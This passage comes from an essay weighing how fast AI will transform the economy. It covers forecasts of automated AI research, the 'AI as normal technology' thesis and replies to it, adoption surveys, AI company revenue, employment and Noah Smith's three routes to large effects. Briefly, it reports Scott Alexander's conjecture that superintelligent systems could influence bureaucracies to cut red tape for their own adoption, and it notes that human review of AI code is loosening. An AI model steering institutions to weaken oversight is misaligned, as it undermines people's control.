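Forecasts have shifted towards Clark's view. A METR survey published in August 2025 asked how likely it was that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. After METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that people are reacting to a few points on one chart, when the companies had been describing the same trend for months.

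Clark's forecast requires AI to do every essential step, including those it is currently worst at. Anthropic's ratings show that AI can progress quickly on the easier part, with the share of work led by Claude rising from almost none to a quarter in about half a year. But the ratings included no task that Claude had completed entirely by itself, and for the forecast to be correct, AI would have to be able to complete all of them alone in a little over two years.

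## From capable systems to changes in the economy

The sceptics' fifth premise is that people and institutions have to adopt a result before it has much effect. Even an AI that could do all of AI research by itself would change little until people used it for something else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this premise in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

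### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an idea to its effects into four stages. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Products have to be reliable, not just capable |
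| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

A record test score is evidence about the first row only. Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers find out what to fix by watching people use a product. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, took a few hours to become better at chess than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers could let them into harder traffic, and learn from it, only after the cars had proved safe in easier traffic.

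The historical model for the last stage is the electrification of factories. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came after firms rebuilt their factories on a single floor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

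Electric generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but productivity in American manufacturing did not rise sharply until the 1920s, about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David (1990) notes that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. He writes that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", echoing the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers. Steam took longer. The IMF (2025) cites research by Nicholas Crafts that dates its productivity gains to after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's first engines went to work.

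Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

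### What Narayanan and Kapoor added later

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor responded to readers who had taken disappointment with GPT-5 as support for the view that AI is a normal technology. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep rising fast, and they do not predict that capabilities will stop improving. How good or bad a new model is therefore shouldn't change anyone's confidence in their argument.

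They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

But when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, the use of thinking models shot up, although users hadn't learned a new habit. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation is therefore poor product design, which companies can fix quickly. They can't fix air traffic control the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

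They also argue that AI is arriving in a world that already has a great deal of technology and regulation. Earlier software has already delivered most of the easy gains, so AI seldom speeds up the part of a job that delays the rest. In law and science, they add, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many pages, the lawyers do more work and the court's decision is no better.

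They say that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They must mean a strong form of it, since AI already helps to build its successors. Their forecast for the economy therefore depends partly on the feedback loop in AI research, which they otherwise treat as a side issue.

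It is unclear what evidence would refute the view that AI is a normal technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed it, describe its core as almost a tautology: AI has effects when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it. That would be true however fast AI progressed. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the view fits much of the evidence so far, counts bubbles, monopolies, displaced workers and an early period of safety chaos as normal for a new technology, a list so broad that nearly any outcome would fit it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that machines able to do most human work would not be normal even if they took decades to arrive. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, but it is unclear what work they would move to if machines could do that too.

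*AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but says slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about AI. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it does not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the large effects will take decades, which is what matters for the pace of change. That claim could still turn out to be false.

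### Reasons AI might spread faster

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan just types in the plan, often without telling anyone. Alexander, a doctor himself, says he and a growing number of colleagues do this regularly.

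To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed new motors and eventually a new building, whereas most office workers already have all the equipment AI requires. People can also instruct AI in ordinary language, so it can fit into a job roughly as an assistant would.

The figures cited on both sides depend heavily on how use is defined. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The questions were different, and neither figure measures how often doctors consult AI or whether they act on its answers. Alexander also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It has the same weakness, because summarising a document counts as much as drafting an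 argument.

He is more persuasive about caution. People do not always wait for proof that a tool is reliable, even when a lot is at stake. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. In April 2025, journalists noticed that the formula behind new American tariffs matched what several chatbots suggested when asked for one. The government denied using AI, so the match may be a coincidence.

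Alexander also argues that in his scenario the only adopters who matter much are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay an intelligence explosion. Superintelligent systems could then help with their own adoption, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The claim about AI companies has held up well, since Anthropic's engineers took up AI coding far faster than other programmers did. The claim about red tape remains a conjecture, because AI can easily write a good case for changing a rule, but officials often reject good cases.

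Copying could speed up adoption too. Once a firm has adapted an AI system to a job, it can run as many copies as it can pay for. Second Thoughts, discussed below, quotes Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google might one day make a million copies of AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their judgement and unwritten knowledge intact. Firms would still have to reorganise work around the copies, but they would not have to teach each one the job.

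### Newman's prediction and choice

In *Lab vs. Life* (Second Thoughts, 2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman looks for the assumptions that separate *AI 2027* from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence almost entirely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't get that far without lessons from real use, so each advance has to spread before the next can follow. Newman identifies several other disagreements, including whether skill at programming carries over to other work, whether the world is too unpredictable for superior intelligence to help much, and whether people will keep AI under close supervision.

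He thinks these mostly come down to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people not to give up supervision and other safety measures to get the benefits sooner.

Since then, companies have trained AI to a very high level in mathematics and programming, largely on problems that a computer can check, without waiting for the public to use it. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view in those fields. There is less sign that the ability carries over to other work, since agents that could do all the engineering for a research project still wrote papers that experts rejected.

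Supervision of AI is loosening in places. The software company that set out to double its output let the share of code changes reviewed by people fall. The European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, and they could be right that people should supervise AI closely even if people don't end up doing so.

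### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI adoption give very different results depending on whether they count users or hours of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. From those hours, the study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

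Both ends of that range imply that AI made people about 25% more productive while they were using it. If the gain stayed at 25% and people used AI for every hour of work, output per hour would rise by a quarter. Spread over ten years, that is an extra 2.3% a year, which would be a historic boom but not an explosion. A larger gain would have to come from better AI or reorganised work.

Companies have adopted AI at a steady pace. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by the spring of 2031. If the share instead kept growing by the same percentage every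 eight months, it would double in a little over two years. Eight months of data is too little to tell which is more likely.

The Census figure counts every firm equally, whether it is a corner shop or a bank with 100,000 employees. Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of agents, a more capable kind of AI, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on their operating profit was flat at 37%.

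ChatGPT has spread much faster than the use of AI at work. A well-known chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until your friends join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that two months is long enough to attract the curious but not for anyone to change how they work, and that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. But a weekly user may have asked only one question, and it may have had nothing to do with work.

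### Explosive revenue, ordinary productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than any other measure of AI's effect. The usual figure is annualised revenue, which scales revenue from the latest month or so up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than revenue over the past 12 months.

| Company and date | Annualised revenue | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
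| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Axios, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Reuters, from one unnamed source |

The last two rows need the most caution. The two OpenAI figures from 2026 appeared less than seven weeks apart, and revenue is unlikely to have risen by three-quarters in that time. One figure may have been out of date, or they may measure different things. None of these figures comes from published, audited accounts. Even so, the confirmed figures show revenue more than tripling in a year, from $6 billion to over $20 billion.

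Nothing similar has appeared in the economy as a whole. Noahpinion described American productivity growth in 2026 as fairly robust but nothing amazing. Productivity grew by about 3% a year during the computer and internet boom of 1995 to 2004, and by about 1.5% a year over the following 15 years. One of the most important technologies of the century therefore raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade. If AI had done the same from 2024, it would take several years to distinguish the effect from an ordinary upswing.

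AI revenue can grow explosively while productivity looks ordinary because AI is still a tiny part of the economy. Taken at face value, OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest revenue figures add up to $135 billion. That is less than half of 1% of the American economy, which is worth over $30 trillion, and some of the revenue comes from other countries. According to the IMF, Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came late partly because the industries that used it were at first too small to affect overall productivity much.

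Suppose an AI industry starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year, while everything else grows by 2%.

| Year | AI's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 7% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 18% | 15.8% |

Hardly anyone would notice for two years, but by the fifth year the economy would be growing almost eight times as fast as before. Ordinary productivity today is therefore poor evidence against rapid change later in the decade. It is equally poor evidence for such change, because most industries that triple their sales for a few years soon stop growing that fast. In the weak-link models, each additional unit of AI's output should be worth less as other inputs run short, which is a reason to expect the same slowdown for AI.

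Revenue also measures what customers pay, not what the economy gains. If a company pays an AI firm $1 million for translations it used to buy from an agency at the same price, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but output doesn't rise until the translators find other work. When rival law firms buy AI to outdo each other, revenue rises and the public may gain nothing. Revenue can also understate the gains, since a student who learns algebra from a free chatbot adds nothing to revenue or to measured output. But the data on new apps, where supply jumped and total use did not, suggest that unmeasured gains don't amount to a boom, at least in consumer software.

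### Jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan contrasts this prediction with official projections that the profession will grow for decades. He suspects this is because a job is more than a list of tasks, not because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks.

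Noahpinion reports no significant disruption to American employment overall, though people are staying in their jobs longer. It also notes that slightly more people drive long-distance lorries than a decade ago. The clearest exception is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap could have other causes, such as software companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. But an effect of AI should show up first among young workers, because firms find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss an experienced employee.

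### Smith's three routes to a large effect

The economist Noah Smith accepts much of the sceptics' case. In the same essay on Noahpinion, he allows that human intelligence may already be close to the useful limit, in which case machines will never be as far above people as people are above dogs. He then describes three ways AI could still transform the economy, all of which rely on things that computers do well and people do badly.

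If Smith is right, the world could change enormously even if AI stopped getting smarter. This would contradict both believers in an explosion and their critics, who tend to agree that a great transformation would need an explosion and argue about whether one will happen.

The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling. AI workers can be copied, so a country can add more of them by reinvesting part of its income in data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. In a simple growth model, ten times as many machines with the same number of workers raise output only about 2.2-fold, because workers become scarce. If the machines could also do everything the workers do, output would rise tenfold.

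There is good evidence, such as the rewrite of Bun by many copies of Claude, that copying works for mental tasks, but much less evidence that it raises total output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited amounts of all cognitive work would raise total output by only about 19% if nothing else changed. Smith accepts that many tasks are physical but expects robots, helped by cheap batteries, to do them. This has barely begun, as the example of the lorry drivers shows. Copying also does little when a new idea is needed. Newman, in Second Thoughts, wonders whether we already have enough Nobel-level scientists to make most of the discoveries that are currently within reach.

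**Capturing know-how.** The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody can steal the technique because nobody knows all of it. It consists of many small tricks spread among many employees, who don't always realise they are using them. Chinese firms have built up similar knowledge over 40 years of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Smith imagines an American refinery that records its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and propose small changes. The refinery would test these and keep the ones that worked.

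He offers this as a possibility, without an example of a factory that has done it. The nearest evidence comes from offices. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI trained on past conversations. With the AI, agents resolved roughly 15% more problems per hour. Newcomers gained about twice as much, while the most experienced agents gained little, which suggests that the AI was passing on what the best agents already did. But support conversations are already text, whereas a recording of a mirror polisher's hands leaves out how the glass feels. Workers may also refuse to cooperate, as Frey warned. The trial and error would take time too, because each change to a process has to be tried on real equipment.

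**Patterns too complex to state.** Linguists spent decades looking for rules that explain how people use language and made little progress, yet language models now write fluently, though no one can list the rules they follow. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws". He suspects that others exist in economics, politics, turbulent air or the hot plasma inside a fusion reactor, and that AI could exploit them even if no person ever understood them.

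The best evidence for this route comes from natural science, where examples include AlphaFold and GraphCast. GraphCast, a weather model Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers checked. Both models learned from large, well-organized archives of data, so this route is available mainly where such archives exist.

In politics and economics, the evidence so far is against Smith. If AI had found hidden laws of society, it should be forecasting events much better than the best people, but it has only matched them. It has also done worse on conditional questions, which a usable law would have to help answer. Smith needs regularities that let people control a system, and people can use a pattern to predict well without knowing what to change.

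All three routes still depend on adoption. Somebody has to build the data centres and robots, persuade workers to wear the sensors, and collect the archives. Only capturing know-how could begin on a large scale with today's models and mostly existing equipment, so it would be the quickest test of whether firms, rather than AI, now limit the pace of change.
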